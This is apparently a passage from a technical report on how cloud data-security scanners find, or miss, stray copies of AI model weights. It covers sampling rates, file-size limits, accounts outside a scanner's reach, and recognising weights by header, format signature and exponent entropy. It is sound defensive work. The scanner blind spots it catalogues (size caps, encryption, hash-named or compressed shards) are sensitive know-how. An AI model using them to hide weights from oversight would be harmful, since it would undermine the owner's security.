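| Defender for Cloud | Three clouds, with exclusions | No | No | No |
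| Zscaler DSPM | Three clouds | AWS and Azure | Not stated | Not stated |
| Proofpoint DSPM | Three clouds | AWS | Not stated | Not stated, though it has a relevant permission |
| Netskope DSPM | Three clouds | Three clouds | Automatic discovery mentions only attached volumes | Not stated |
| Cortex Data Security | Three clouds | Three clouds | Not stated, though it has permission | Permissions appear to rule it out |

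### Disks that a scanner can't make sense of

A scanner with permission to copy a disk may still be unable to read the files on it. Engineers often combine several volumes into one large, fast disk by striping, which writes successive chunks of data to each volume in turn. If the example company had striped its data across four volumes, each would hold about a quarter of every shard, in scattered pieces. A scanner that copied and mounted the volumes one at a time would find no usable file system on any of them. To read the files, it would have to recognize that the four volumes belong together, copy them all at the same moment, and reassemble them. Microsoft's machine scan doesn't support disks in a Linux RAID array, which is a standard way to stripe data, or disks that use ZFS, a file system that can span several disks.

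If someone has since deleted one of the four striped volumes and it has no snapshot, the other three don't contain a complete model, so failing to find them is much less serious than failing to find an intact copy.

Large training runs often use a parallel file system such as Lustre, which spreads files over many servers so that hundreds of machines can read them at once. Any one server's disk may hold only fragments of a file, so a scanner needs to connect to the file system over the network, as the training machines do. Netskope can scan some of Amazon's shared file systems, including the Windows and NetApp versions of its FSx service, but doesn't list the Lustre version. For AWS file storage, Cortex lists only S3 and EBS. Omitting parallel file systems could cause a scanner to miss checkpoints, because a training run may save them there first.

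Machines for AI work also often have fast disks built into the physical server. AWS can't take snapshots of these disks, so agentless scanning would miss a download cache stored on one. An agent running on the machine could read it. AWS erases the disks when the machine stops, but a machine that nobody turns off can keep a cached copy for months.

Microsoft says that its agentless scan skips an entire Azure machine if the machine has even one high-performance Ultra or Premium v2 disk. The scan would therefore miss model weights stored on an ordinary disk attached to the same machine.

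Encryption can stop a scanner from reading volumes and snapshots as well as buckets. To scan Azure disks encrypted with a customer's own key, Microsoft needs extra permissions on the vault that holds the key. Tenable's scanner needs access to the key for each encrypted snapshot. The decryption permissions listed for Netskope's manual setup work only through Amazon's database service, so they don't appear to cover an EBS volume encrypted with the customer's own key. If the engineer encrypted the shards before uploading them and kept the key outside the cloud, no cloud permission would let a scanner read them.

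A scanner that can't read data because it lacks the key should report the failure, because someone else in the company may still have access. If the company has permanently deleted the key, the weights are unreadable to a thief too, so missing them does little harm.

### Copies in other accounts

A tool can scan only the accounts connected to it. When a customer connects a whole organisation at once, Cortex installs its roles in every member account under the part of the organisation the customer selects, and Netskope can automatically discover new data stores as they appear. But an account that an engineer opened with a personal credit card isn't a member, and neither are the accounts of a newly acquired company until someone adds them.

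Copies can also leave the organisation for legitimate reasons. AWS lets customers share a snapshot with other accounts, whose users can create volumes from it. Suppose the example company shares its snapshot with a cloud partner that will run the model for customers. The partner creates a volume and now has all 30 shards in an account where the company's scanner has no role. If the company later stops sharing the snapshot, the partner can't make more volumes from it, but the existing volume remains. A customer that receives the weights to run in its own account also holds a copy the scanner can't reach.

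The company can check each snapshot's sharing settings and each bucket's access rules to see which accounts currently have access. It then knows whom to ask about copies, although it can't identify accounts that have since lost access unless it kept logs. Unencrypted snapshots need particular attention because AWS allows customers to share them with the public.

Recall counts only weight files inside the searched organisation, so it doesn't account for copies held elsewhere. The company could find all 90 of its own files, for a recall of 100%, while a former partner still had a complete copy of the model.

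## Which files a scanner opens: sampling, size limits and cost

A scanner usually lists every file in a bucket or disk it can reach, recording metadata such as each file's name, path, size and date. It opens only some of those files to read all or part of their contents. A scanner could list all 30 shards in the example company's bucket without opening any, and the model would then appear in the inventory as 140 GB of unclassified files.

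The storage company NetApp lets customers choose between a mapping scan and a classification scan. NetApp's *Activate scanning on your data sources* (2026) describes mapping as very quick because it doesn't look inside the files. Just listing the files in a very large bucket can still take many requests, and Netskope estimates over a million for a bucket with a billion files. Netskope's product can instead read an inventory that AWS prepares, though the first inventory can take up to 48 hours to arrive.

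### The price of reading a petabyte

Opening every file is expensive. In the Northern Virginia examples in its *Pricing overview*, AWS charges $1 for each gigabyte that Macie inspects and $0.01 a month for every 100,000 objects it monitors. At a flat $1 per gigabyte, inspecting a petabyte (a million gigabytes) costs $1 million, and monitoring it costs another $100 a month if it consists of a billion 1 MB files.

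The actual bill for reading a petabyte would be lower than $1 million, because AWS gives volume discounts. An announcement about Macie's cost estimator (AWS, 2021) mentions the discount tiers, and Vantage's pricing guide, *Macie*, describes a tiered charge per gigabyte. AWS adds its usual charges for requests to S3. The $1 million figure also assumes that Macie supports every file format in the petabyte, since it neither reads nor charges for files in formats it doesn't support.

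At $1 per gigabyte, reading the 140 GB example model would cost only $140, but the company doesn't know which files to read.

AWS also limits how much data Macie reads. Targeted jobs, which customers set up for particular buckets, can read up to 5 TB per account per month by default. At that rate, reading a petabyte in one account would take nearly 17 years, so a customer who wanted to read it all would have to ask for a higher quota.

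Macie's automated discovery, which samples files from all of an account's buckets, costs far less. The free trial inspects up to 150 GB, and AWS warns that the trial can underestimate later usage for accounts with more than 150 TB. This suggests that automated discovery inspects roughly a thousandth of an account's data in a month, which would cost about $1,000 for a petabyte.

Reading files also takes time: a single connection running at 1 GB per second would need eleven and a half days to read a petabyte. Sentra (2026), a DSPM vendor, reports that its product discovered and classified 9 petabytes in under 72 hours in an evaluation for a Fortune 500 company. Reading every byte that quickly would take about 35 GB per second. Sentra credits clustering and sampling for the speed, so the product presumably classified most of the files without opening them. Sentra also reports more than 98% accuracy,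 but overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a scanner finds rare files. A scanner that misclassified only 30 shards among a billion files would be 99.999997% accurate.

Some vendors don't charge by the gigabyte. AWS Marketplace lists Netskope's DSPM at $162,500 a year for 25 data stores, and the licence is based on the number of stores and objects. A 140 GB file adds no more to that fee than a small one, although the customer may still pay AWS for the machines that read it.

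### How scanners choose what to read

The simplest method is to open a percentage of the files. If a customer sets a Macie job to less than 100%, Macie picks that share of the eligible objects at random and reads all the data in them, according to AWS's documentation for the *samplingPercentage* setting. At 10%, a 4.7 GB model shard has a one in ten chance of being picked, and if it is, the customer pays to scan the whole file.

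Other scanners stop after a fixed number of files. As of October 2025, Netskope retrieved at most 1,000 files per scan of an EBS volume. This cap applied even at a 100% sampling rate, and later scans covered the remaining files. Netskope's *Connecting to AWS S3 Data Stores* gave the same maximum for buckets. Netskope has since introduced a different method, Smart Scan, as the default for S3 buckets and Windows-style file shares. Smart Scan doesn't cover EBS, so the 1,000-file cap may still apply to volumes, though customers would need to confirm this with Netskope.

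Google Cloud's *Sensitive data discovery for Amazon S3* says the service uses heuristics to decide how much to sample from each bucket and within particular files. In August 2025, Google Cloud gave the usual maximum as 30 GB and 7,000 files per bucket. Only six complete model weight shards would fit in 30 GB. Spread evenly over 7,000 files, 30 GB is about 4 MB per file.

A scanner can also open many files but read only a small part of each. According to Google Cloud's *Supported file types and scanning modes*, customers can limit how many bytes an inspection job reads from each file and choose whether it starts at the top or at a random position. The starting point matters if a format keeps its identifying information at the beginning. Google's example is an Avro file, a common format for large datasets, with a 50 KB header followed by 2 MB blocks of data. A small sample from a random position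 may miss the header, and the scanner then has to treat the file as generic binary data. A 1 MB sample from a random position in a 4.7 GB shard would include the first byte only about once in 4,700 tries. The scanner could instead read the first megabyte of all 30 shards, which is only 30 MB in total.

The discovery scan from Forcepoint, a DLP vendor, checks files over 100 MB only by name, size and a fingerprint made from the first and last 5 MB. If the example company had registered its official shards, the scanner might match an exact copy after reading 10 MB of it. But the product reports a match only if the content is identical, so a fingerprint wouldn't find a version that someone had trained further or saved in another format.

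The newest products mostly group similar files and open a few from each group. Sentra's *How Modern Data Security Discovers Sensitive Data at Cloud Scale* (2026) gives the example of application logs stored in a separate folder for each day. The logs have the same structure, so the scanner treats them as one dataset, reads a small sample and infers what the rest contain. It forms the groups from metadata such as paths and naming patterns, without opening any files. Customers can turn sampling off for particular data sources, which would make sense for a bucket that a machine learning team uses.

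### The chance of missing every shard

For a random sample, the chance of missing the whole model is easy to calculate. Suppose a store holds N files, k of them are shards of one model, and the scanner opens n files at random. Then:

P(no shard opened) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − n/N)^k

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n files from N, and C(N − k, n) is the number of those choices that contain none of the model's k shards. The scanner is equally likely to make any of the choices, so the probability that it misses the model completely is the second number divided by the first.

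The approximation on the right treats each shard as having an independent chance, n/N, of being sampled. It slightly overstates the risk of missing the model, because each shard the sample misses makes the others slightly more likely to be included. In a bucket of 300 files, 30 of them shards, a 10% sample misses the model 3.6% of the time, while the approximation gives 4.2%. The difference is negligible in larger stores.

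| Weight files in the store | Sample | Chance that the scanner opens none |
|---|---|---|
| 30 shards | 10% of files | About 4% |
| One unsplit file | 10% of files | 90% |
| 30 shards among 1 million files | 1,000 files | About 97% |

Splitting the model makes it much more likely to be found. At 10% sampling, the scanner opens three of the 30 shards on average, and any one of them could lead a person to the rest. If the engineer had saved the same weights as a single 140 GB file, the scanner would probably never open it. Recall counted by file does not show this difference, because the average weight file has a 10% chance of being opened in both cases.

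A store with a million files isn't unusual, since a data disk can easily hold that many training images. With a cap of 1,000 files, each scan opens a thousandth of them. If each scan opens files that earlier scans skipped, the chance of having opened at least one of the 30 shards reaches 50% after 23 scans and 95% after 95, or about three months of daily scanning. An unsplit file would need 950 daily scans, more than two and a half years, to reach 95%.

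According to AWS, a periodic Macie job evaluates the existing data in a bucket once and then inspects only new objects. If the customer sets the job to sample 10% of objects, it may never inspect a forgotten file that the first sample missed.

### Why sampling works better for customer records

Customer records appear in many files, so a small sample can find them. If 1% of the million files contain customer records, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of those files, and would include none only about once in 23,000 tries. After finding a few, the scanner can correctly label the store as containing customer data. Anyone who needs to know about every file can then order a full scan.

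Sampling works even better on databases. Netskope takes 50 non-empty values from each field by default, which is usually enough to show that a column contains email addresses, even if it has millions of rows.

The example model makes up only 0.003% of the million files, but it could account for most of the data. If the other files average 100 KB, they total 100 GB, compared with the model's 140 GB. A scanner that gave each file a chance proportional to its size would probably pick one of the model's shards on its first or second try, while one that gives every file the same chance will probably miss them all.

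A clean result from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that a store has no weights. Even if the store held 3,000 weight files, enough for 100 copies of the example model, a random sample of 1,000 files would miss all of them about 5% of the time. This assumes the classifier recognises every weight file the scanner opens.

### When the sample isn't random

Sampling from groups of similar files can be much better than random sampling for finding weights. According to AWS's *How automated sensitive data discovery works*, Macie's automated discovery groups objects by characteristics such as bucket, folder prefix, storage class, file extension and modification date, then samples from each group. Thirty numbered shards in one folder would form an obvious group, so a scanner that opened one file from every group would open a shard no matter how many other files surrounded them. A single 140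 GB file could also get its own group if its extension or size were unusual for the store.

But grouping can also mislabel files. A scanner that groups files by name and extension might put a hash-named shard from a Hugging Face download cache with other unlabelled files. If it then opened a small text file from that group and assumed the rest were similar, it would give the shard the text file's label. Random sampling would at least leave the shard unclassified.

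Macie also prioritises new and recently changed objects, which helps keep its assessment current but puts a two-year-old checkpoint near the back of the queue. It can reach older objects eventually, because it keeps sampling and doesn't repeat its analysis of unchanged objects. It also gives priority to buckets it hasn't analysed yet, which would help a forgotten bucket get sampled at least once.

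Some scanners use earlier results to choose which files to open next. AWS describes such a feedback loop in Macie. According to Netskope's release notes for version 12.3 of its DSPM, Smart Scan goes deeper into high-risk areas and lighter on areas that show no risk. If the classifier can't recognise weights, a folder full of weight shards appears to carry no risk, and the scanner is less likely to return to it. A customer who later improved the classifier might need to restart the scan from the beginning.

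Smart Scan's target also counts kinds of data rather than files. According to Netskope's *Data Store Smart Scan*, the tool identifies at least 90% of the "Entity Data Types" in a store, such as email addresses or card numbers. In a store with ten types, one of them model weights, Smart Scan could meet the target by finding the other nine. If the product has no data type for weights, missing them doesn't affect the percentage.

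Netskope's statements about small stores conflict. According to the release notes, Smart Scan always reads stores with 10,000 files or fewer in full, which would include a bucket set up just to transfer the example model. The Smart Scan documentation describes grouping and sampling in stores of any size. Customers can check their own case in the inventory, which shows the total number of files next to the number scanned. They can also switch to Advanced Scan and set the percentage themselves.

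A high sampling rate can be misleading if the scanner filters the files first. Google Cloud's *Inspect storage with sampling* includes sample code that scans 90% of a bucket, but only text files under 200 bytes. That code is only a demonstration, but real products also apply filters. Macie, for example, restricts scans by storage class and file format. A scanner never opens a weight file that its filters exclude, even at a sampling rate of 100%.

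### Size limits

Many scanners don't open files above a certain size, and the limits range from a few megabytes to 100 GB. The low limits are mostly in products designed to read documents. Google Cloud's discovery service has a limit of 30 MiB (about 31 MB) for PDFs and Microsoft Office files and 4 MiB for images, but these limits don't apply to other file types. Palo Alto Networks' *Supported File Types for Scanning Assets* gives a 25 MB limit that applies to files in online applications but not to files in cloud buckets.

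Fortinet's limit is more relevant because it applies to DSPM scans of cloud storage. Customers can set the maximum file size from 1 to 50 MB, and the default is 5 MB. Fortinet advises lowering it to save time and money. A 4.7 GB shard is 94 times the highest setting, and an engineer would have to split the example model into at least 2,800 pieces to get each one under 50 MB.

In late 2025, Netskope's file size limit was 1 GB for everything except images, on both EBS volumes and S3 buckets. Its 1,000-file cap therefore doesn't affect whether it finds the example company's shards. Even if daily scans covered all million files over three years, they would skip every shard because it exceeds the size limit.

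Macie's size limits depend on the file format. AWS Fundamentals, an independent guide, lists 20 GB for text files, 8 GB for Parquet files (a format for large tables) and gzip archives, and 1,024 MB for PDFs. If the engineer had compressed each shard separately with gzip, Macie could open the archives, but it could scan the shards inside only if it supported their format. A gzip archive of the whole model would almost certainly be too large.

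GuardDuty's Malware Protection for S3, a malware scanner, has the highest limit, at 100 GB per object, according to AWS's *Quotas in Malware Protection for S3*. AWS raised the limit from 5 GB in September 2025, as its *Malware Protection for S3 Expands File Size and Archive Scanning Limits* (2025) reports. The 4.7 GB shards would have fitted just under the old limit. Microsoft's 10 GB limit for scanning AI models would also allow a shard but not the unsplit file.

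| Scanner | Files the limit applies to | Limit | Does 4.7 GB fit? | Does 140 GB fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud discovery | PDFs and Office documents | 30 MiB | No | No |
| Palo Alto Networks Data Security | Files in online applications | 25 MB | No | No |
| Fortinet DSPM | Files in cloud storage | 5 MB by default, 50 MB at most | No | No |
| Forcepoint discovery | Files whose text it extracts | 100 MB | No | No |
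| Netskope DSPM, late 2025 | Non-image files in S3 and EBS | 1 GB | No | No |
| Amazon Macie | Gzip archives | 8 GB | Yes | No |
| GuardDuty malware scan | S3 objects | 100 GB | Yes | No |

None of these scanners would fully read the single 140 GB file. AWS tells customers with objects over GuardDuty's size limit to contact support, which may be able to raise it.

GuardDuty wouldn't solve the company's problem even if the shards were within its size limit. It scans objects as people upload them, so it wouldn't automatically scan a model already in the bucket. Customers can also protect only 25 buckets per account in each region, and the forgotten bucket would have to be one of them. But GuardDuty shows that a commercial scanner can read multi-gigabyte files. The much lower limits in data security products are mostly a choice about cost and speed, which is sensible for products designed for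 files such as spreadsheets.

Small files saved with a model can fall within a scanner's size limit even when the weight shards are too large to scan. For example, the configuration file in Meta's public model is 873 bytes, well below even Fortinet's lowest setting. It contains no weights, but scanning it might help identify the 140 GB of weights stored beside it.

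## How a weight file can be recognised from its name and its bytes

A file's name often shows that it is a weight file. When it doesn't, the first few kilobytes are usually enough to tell, even if the file is 140 GB. Files are harder to recognise when they have no readable header, as with some pieces of training checkpoints, or when someone has compressed or encrypted them.

### File names

Extensions such as `.safetensors` and `.gguf` almost always indicate a model, because little else uses them. But PyTorch, a popular framework for training models, commonly saves weights as `.pt`, `.pth` or `.bin`, which are less specific, and a `.bin` file can contain almost any kind of data.

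A name can also describe the model. GGUF is a format for models that run on the ggml software library, and ggml's *gguf.md* sets out a naming convention for it. A file named `Grok-100B-v1.0-Q4_0-00003-of-00009.gguf` would be the third of nine shards of a model with 100 billion parameters, stored in roughly 4 bits each. According to the same document, though, existing names vary too much for software to parse them all.

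*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) checked 100 Android apps that contain models and found that 24 followed no clear naming convention. Some models had no extension, and others had generic ones such as `.dat`. The paper's detector therefore also looked for words such as "models" in a file's path, ignored very small files and rejected unlikely extensions such as `.jpg`. In two samples of 100 files that the detector flagged, 91 and 97 were models. False positives were therefore rare, but the samples don't show how many models the detector missed.

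Weight files probably have more regular names in cloud storage than in phone apps, since training libraries choose many of the names. But a search by extension could miss all 30 of the example company's shards in a Hugging Face download cache, which names files by hash.

### Safetensors, byte by byte

Suppose the shards are in safetensors, Hugging Face's format for storing tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up a model). According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first 8 bytes of a file hold a whole number, N, in little-endian order (least significant byte first). The next N bytes are a header in JSON, a text format for labelled data. The header gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is raw numbers.

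The library's source code, safetensors' *tensor.rs*, includes a complete file only 84 bytes long. Its first byte is 3C in hexadecimal, or 60, and seven zero bytes follow. Then comes a 60-byte header:

```
{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

This describes one tensor, named "test", a 2 × 2 table of 32-bit integers. Four integers of 4 bytes each need 16 bytes, which matches the range given by the offsets. The file's three parts add up to its full length, 8 + 60 + 16 = 84 bytes.

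Headers of real models work the same way. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows an entry from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for a tensor named `h.10.ln_1.weight`. The tensor has 768 numbers of 4 bytes each, so its start and end offsets are 3,072 bytes apart.

Safetensors has no file signature, which is a fixed sequence of bytes, usually at the start of a file, that identifies its format. The first bytes depend on the length of the header, so two shards of the same model can start differently. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) recommended adding a signature and a version number before more people adopted the format. Hugging Face fixed nine of the ten specific problems the audit found, but the current specification still has no signature. Adding one now wouldn't help much with forgotten files, because old copies without it will remain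 usable. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* promises that existing files will keep working.

A classifier therefore has to test whether the header makes sense. The pseudocode below follows the library's own checks, with two changes to suit a search:

```
n = first 8 bytes, as a little-endian whole number
if n > 100,000,000 or 8 + n > file size: not safetensors

header = next n bytes, parsed as JSON
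if parsing fails or header lists no tensors: not safetensors

position = 0
for each tensor, in order of its offsets:
    begin, end = the tensor's data_offsets
    expected = (product of shape) × (bits per number) / 8
    if begin ≠ position or end − begin ≠ expected: not safetensors
    position = end

if 8 + n + position = file size: safetensors
otherwise: safetensors, but incomplete or with extra data
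```

Most other files fail these checks early. Ordinary text exceeds the 100 million limit, because eight letters read as a whole number come to more than four quintillion. Random bytes would fall within that limit only about once in 184 billion files. Some binary formats begin with a small number followed by zeros, but to pass they would also need valid JSON in the right place, with consistent offsets.

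One of the changes is to reject a header that lists no tensors, which the library accepts. The other, in the last line, is to report a file whose length doesn't match its header. The library won't load such a file, but an interrupted copy of a shard may contain most of its weights. A classifier also shouldn't reject a header because its first character isn't an opening brace. The specification requires the brace, but the library's developers have commented out the code that would check for it.

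The test needs very little data. Hugging Face reads a header over the internet with two small requests, one for the first 8 bytes and one for the header itself. The GPT-2 entry would take about 85 bytes in a file, so a header listing a thousand similar tensors would be under 100 KB. A scanner with a size limit could safely exempt this test, because the test reads almost none of a 4.7 GB shard.

Passing the test shows that a file contains tensors, but they may not be weights, since someone could also save a dataset in safetensors. The tensor names usually show which it is, because names like `h.10.ln_1.weight` refer to a numbered layer of a network. The classifier can also count the parameters from the header. Hugging Face does this for BLOOM, a public language model, and gets about 176 billion.

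### Signatures in other formats

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, examined 4,023 of the most downloaded model repositories on Hugging Face. They first selected files with any of 16 extensions, including `.bin`, `.pt`, `.safetensors` and `.onnx`. They then identified each file's format from its bytes. They checked for the signatures of NumPy and HDF5, then for an 8-byte length followed by well-formed JSON, which indicates safetensors. After that they checked for the ZIP signature, and finally for the byte that starts a pickle, Python's general format for saving objects.

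They found 22,834 model files. The table gives the number in each format and the bytes each format starts with. Bytes that don't correspond to ordinary characters are in hexadecimal.

| Format | Files found | Start of the file | What else starts that way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | 9,368 | Header length, which varies | No fixed signature |
| PyTorch | 8,063 | `PK 03 04` | Any ZIP file, including Word documents |
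| NumPy | 2,357 | `93 NUMPY` | Any array saved with NumPy |
| ONNX | 1,919 | No signature | Not applicable |
| HDF5 | 581 | `89 HDF` | Scientific datasets |
| Pickle and its variants | 546 | `80` | Any pickled Python object |

None of these formats has a signature that only model files use, so a scanner that relied on such signatures would have recognised none of the 22,834 files. GGUF does have one, but the study didn't count GGUF files because their extension wasn't on the list. A company's private storage will contain a different mix of formats from popular public repositories, and formats have changed since 2024.

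Casey and colleagues selected files by extension before classifying them, and their PyTorch rule depends on that. If a ZIP file didn't match their rules for NumPy or TorchScript (a PyTorch format that includes the model's program code), they classified it as an ordinary PyTorch file. This is reasonable for a `.pt` file in a model repository, but in a company's bucket it would misclassify every Word `.docx` file as a model, because those are ZIP files too. A better rule would check the names inside the archive. PyTorch normally writes an entry named `data.pkl`, which describes the tensors, and puts the numbers in a folder named `data`. The first entry's name is near the start of the file, so a classifier can often find `data.pkl` without reading further.

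Older PyTorch versions saved weights as pickles. The one-byte signature of a pickle is nearly useless alone, since one in 256 random files would match it. A classifier can search a pickle for references to PyTorch, but it shouldn't load the file, because loading a pickle can run code hidden inside. Casey and colleagues planted harmless code in 96% of the files they tried, most of them in pickle-based formats.

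GGUF is the easiest format to recognise. The first 24 bytes of a GGUF file contain the letters "GGUF", a version number, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. The tensor count matters because some GGUF files contain a model's vocabulary but no weights. A search for forgotten models should also include GGML, GGMF and GGJT, three older formats that the ggml project lists as replaced by GGUF.

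ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, is harder to recognise. It uses Google's Protocol Buffers, which have no signature. Casey and colleagues give no byte rule for it, so they presumably relied on the extension. A classifier could try to parse the file and look for the fields that ONNX uses. But Hugging Face notes that Protocol Buffers files can't exceed 2 GB, so large ONNX models keep their weights in separate files. Those files hold raw numbers with no header, and they would contain nearly all the data in a 140 GB model.

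A tool that selects files by extension first also never checks the bytes of a shard named with a hash. Reading the start of every file avoids this but is slow in a bucket with a billion objects. Size is a better first filter for large models. In the earlier example of 30 shards among a million small files, a rule to read the start of any file over 100 MB would probably open few files other than the shards. It would miss small models, whose loss usually matters less, and checkpoints split into small pieces.

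### Pieces of training checkpoints

A large training run uses many processors, and saving from all of them to one file would be slow. PyTorch's distributed checkpoint system lets each process write its own files, with names such as `__0_0.distcp`. A separate file named `.metadata` records where each part of each tensor is stored.

A `.distcp` file usually contains many pieces of tensors, one after another. PyTorch's default has been to save each piece in its ZIP-based format, so the file can begin with the ZIP signature without being a normal archive. Software that opened it as a ZIP archive would find at most the last piece. A classifier that did no further checks might label the file as a damaged ZIP, and a reviewer might then treat deleting it as a low priority.

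Files written by Orbax, a checkpoint library for Google's JAX framework, are even harder to recognise. Orbax divides arrays into chunks and usually compresses them. Depending on the settings, a chunk may be in a file named `0.0`, or it may share a file with other chunks under a long hexadecimal name. The array's shape and number type are recorded elsewhere. A single data file copied out of the folder would have no useful name, no model header and contents that look close to random.

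It makes more sense to classify the whole folder than each file separately. A set of `.distcp` files beside a `.metadata` file is unmistakable, and Orbax also leaves recognisable index files. Engineers normally copy the entire folder because the checkpoint is awkward to load without its index. But some tools hide or skip files whose names start with a dot, so a scanner should explicitly include `.metadata`.

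### Recognising weights without a header

Raw weights have a statistical pattern that a classifier can detect from a small sample. Many large models store each weight in BF16, a 16-bit format with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the mantissa. The exponent shows which two powers of two the number lies between, and the mantissa shows where between them.

Weights cluster around zero, roughly in a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 1/64, about 30% of the weights have absolute values between 1/128 and 1/64, 27% between 1/64 and 1/32, and 19% between 1/256 and 1/128. Numbers in the same interval share an exponent, so three of the 256 possible exponents cover about three quarters of the weights.

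Shannon entropy measures how uneven the exponents are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of numbers with a particular exponent, and the sum covers every exponent that occurs. H would be 8 bits if all 256 possible exponents were equally common, and 0 if every number had the same exponent.

Researchers working on lossless compression, which shrinks a file without losing information, have repeatedly measured exponent entropy because low entropy means the file can be made smaller. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found an exponent entropy of about 2.6 bits in recent language models. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) typically found 2 to 3 bits in a sample that also included image generators and multimodal models. *ZipServ* (2026) reports 2.57 to 2.74 bits for models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with the seven most common exponents covering over 95% of the weights. *NeuralZip* (2026)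 reports a slightly higher range of 2.69 to 3.35 bits. It also found almost no pattern in the other bits, with an entropy near 1 bit for the sign bit and 6.97 bits for the 7 mantissa bits.

These results agree closely enough to base a test on. A classifier could read 64 KiB from a file, treat it as 32,768 BF16 numbers and calculate the entropy of the sign, exponent and mantissa separately. An exponent entropy of around 2.5 to 3.5 bits, with a nearly random sign and mantissa, would suggest weights. The classifier would have to repeat the calculation for other number formats, and for samples that begin in the middle of a number. Unlike the header tests, this one works almost anywhere in the file, so it would suit scanners that sample from random positions. Reading one sample from each of the example company's 90 weight files would total less than 6 MB.

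Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, used a simpler test on models that Apple ships with its devices in its CoreML format. They sampled up to 64 KiB from each parameter file and read up to 4,096 values as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Because they didn't know how long any header might be, they tried seven starting points. A file passed if at least 95% of the values were finite and their standard deviation was below one million.

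Of 687 parameter files, the sampling confirmed 284 as raw floating-point numbers, 281 of them 32-bit and three 16-bit. Another 37 were too small to check. The test couldn't interpret the remaining 366, and Agyemang and colleagues had to read them with software written for each format. So sampling confirmed only 41% of files that they already knew belonged to models. Some of the unconfirmed files weren't neural networks, including 92 entries for decision trees. A large language model's shards should be easier to recognise than the files in this collection.

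The test is also too loose for searching a whole company's storage. Agyemang and colleagues point out that 43 of the 281 files passed only on samples with no variation, and that those 43 held just over half of the data. A block of zeros would pass, and so would a table of small integers, which look like extremely small fractions when read as floating-point numbers. Measuring the exponents would rule out both.

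### Data that looks like weights

Low exponent entropy isn't unique to weights. *LCT* (2026) calculates that random numbers from a standard bell curve have an exponent entropy of 2.545 bits in BF16, slightly below the 2.58 to 2.70 bits it measured in Nemotron-H-8B, an Nvidia language model. A test for low exponent entropy mainly detects floating-point numbers with a concentrated distribution, which a lot of other data also contains.

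| Data in BF16 | Exponent entropy (maximum 8 bits) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of several language models | 2.57–2.74 | *ZipServ* |
| Weights of Nemotron-H-8B | 2.58–2.70 | *LCT* |
| Random numbers from a bell curve | 2.545 | *LCT* |
| Activations of Nemotron-H-8B | 0.63–3.91 | *LCT* |
| Uniformly random bits | 8 | Calculated |

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it runs. Engineers sometimes save large quantities of them for research. *LEXI* (2026) profiled a small model's weights, activations and working memory together, and found an exponent entropy of at most about 3 bits.

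Embeddings, the lists of numbers that vector databases store, may be the most common lookalike. *Embedding Compression via Spherical Coordinates* (2026) reports that ZipNN, a compressor designed for model weights, shrinks 32-bit embeddings by a factor of 1.20, which saves about 5.3 bits per number. If all of that saving comes from the 8-bit exponent, the exponent shrinks to about 2.7 bits, almost exactly what the other papers found for weights.

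Scientific data varies more. Temperatures in kelvin between 256 and 512 all have the same exponent, so the exponents in a weather archive could have an entropy near zero. These temperatures are also all positive, whereas about half of a model's weights are negative. Checking the sign would therefore exclude some measurements, but simulation results spread evenly around zero could still pass. A statistical classifier should report "probably floating-point data" and use the file's size, folder and neighbouring files to decide whether a person needs to review it.

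Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to make the model smaller and faster, weakens the signal further because it removes much of the redundancy that the test looks for. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) reports that BF16 weights have about 4 to 5 redundant bits out of 16, while formats that scale low-precision weights in groups typically take up only 1.1 to 1.3 times the theoretical minimum. For 4-bit weights packed two to a byte, that is roughly 6.2 to 7.3 bits of entropy per byte. Many other binary files fall in the same range, and 4-bit weights have no 8-bit exponent to examine.

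This matters mostly for files without headers. A quantised model in GGUF format still starts with the bytes "GGUF", and its header specifies how each tensor is stored.

### Renaming, archiving, compression and encryption

People rename and pack files for ordinary reasons, such as tidying a folder or saving money on storage. The table shows how each change affects the three main tests for a safetensors shard.

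| Change | Name | Header | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | May fail | Works | Works |
| Uncompressed tar archive | Works on the names inside | Works after skipping the archive's own header | Works |
| Gzip compression | Often works | Works after decompressing the start | Works only after decompression |
| Encrypting only the tensors | Works | Works | Fails |
| Encrypting the whole file | May work | Fails | Fails |

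A tar archive, the usual way to bundle files on Linux, puts a short block before each file that records its name and size. If the engineer bundled the 30 shards this way, the first shard's header would start 512 bytes or a little more into the archive. A classifier that checked only the beginning would identify only a tar file. One that parsed the format could use the recorded sizes to jump from each shard to the next and identify all 30 with a few small reads.

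Compression hides the header and the statistical pattern, and the better a compressor works on weights, the less pattern it leaves. But a classifier can still run the safetensors test on a gzip file by decompressing only the first few kilobytes instead of all 4.7 GB. Compression also affects searches by size. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* describes a compressor for BF16 weights that can reduce them to about 70% of their original size, so the 140 GB model might take up only 98 GB. General-purpose compressors usually save less.

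The encryption that cloud providers apply to buckets and disks doesn't interfere with these tests if the scanner has permission to use the key. But if the file itself is encrypted, its bytes look random, and a classifier without the key has only the name, size and location to work with.

A scanner can use entropy to detect files that are probably encrypted. Sun and colleagues used a threshold of 7.99 bits of entropy per byte, out of a possible 8, and ruled out compressed files by their signatures. Unencrypted models in the phone apps they studied typically had 3.5 to 7.5 bits per byte. But high entropy doesn't reveal what a file contained before encryption, and an encrypted database backup would look the same as an encrypted model.

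Size can be a good clue to an encrypted weight file, because encryption usually adds very little to a file's size. If thirty encrypted files each match the size of an official shard to within a few hundred bytes, they are almost certainly copies of the model's shards. The sizes no longer match if someone bundles and compresses the shards before encrypting them.

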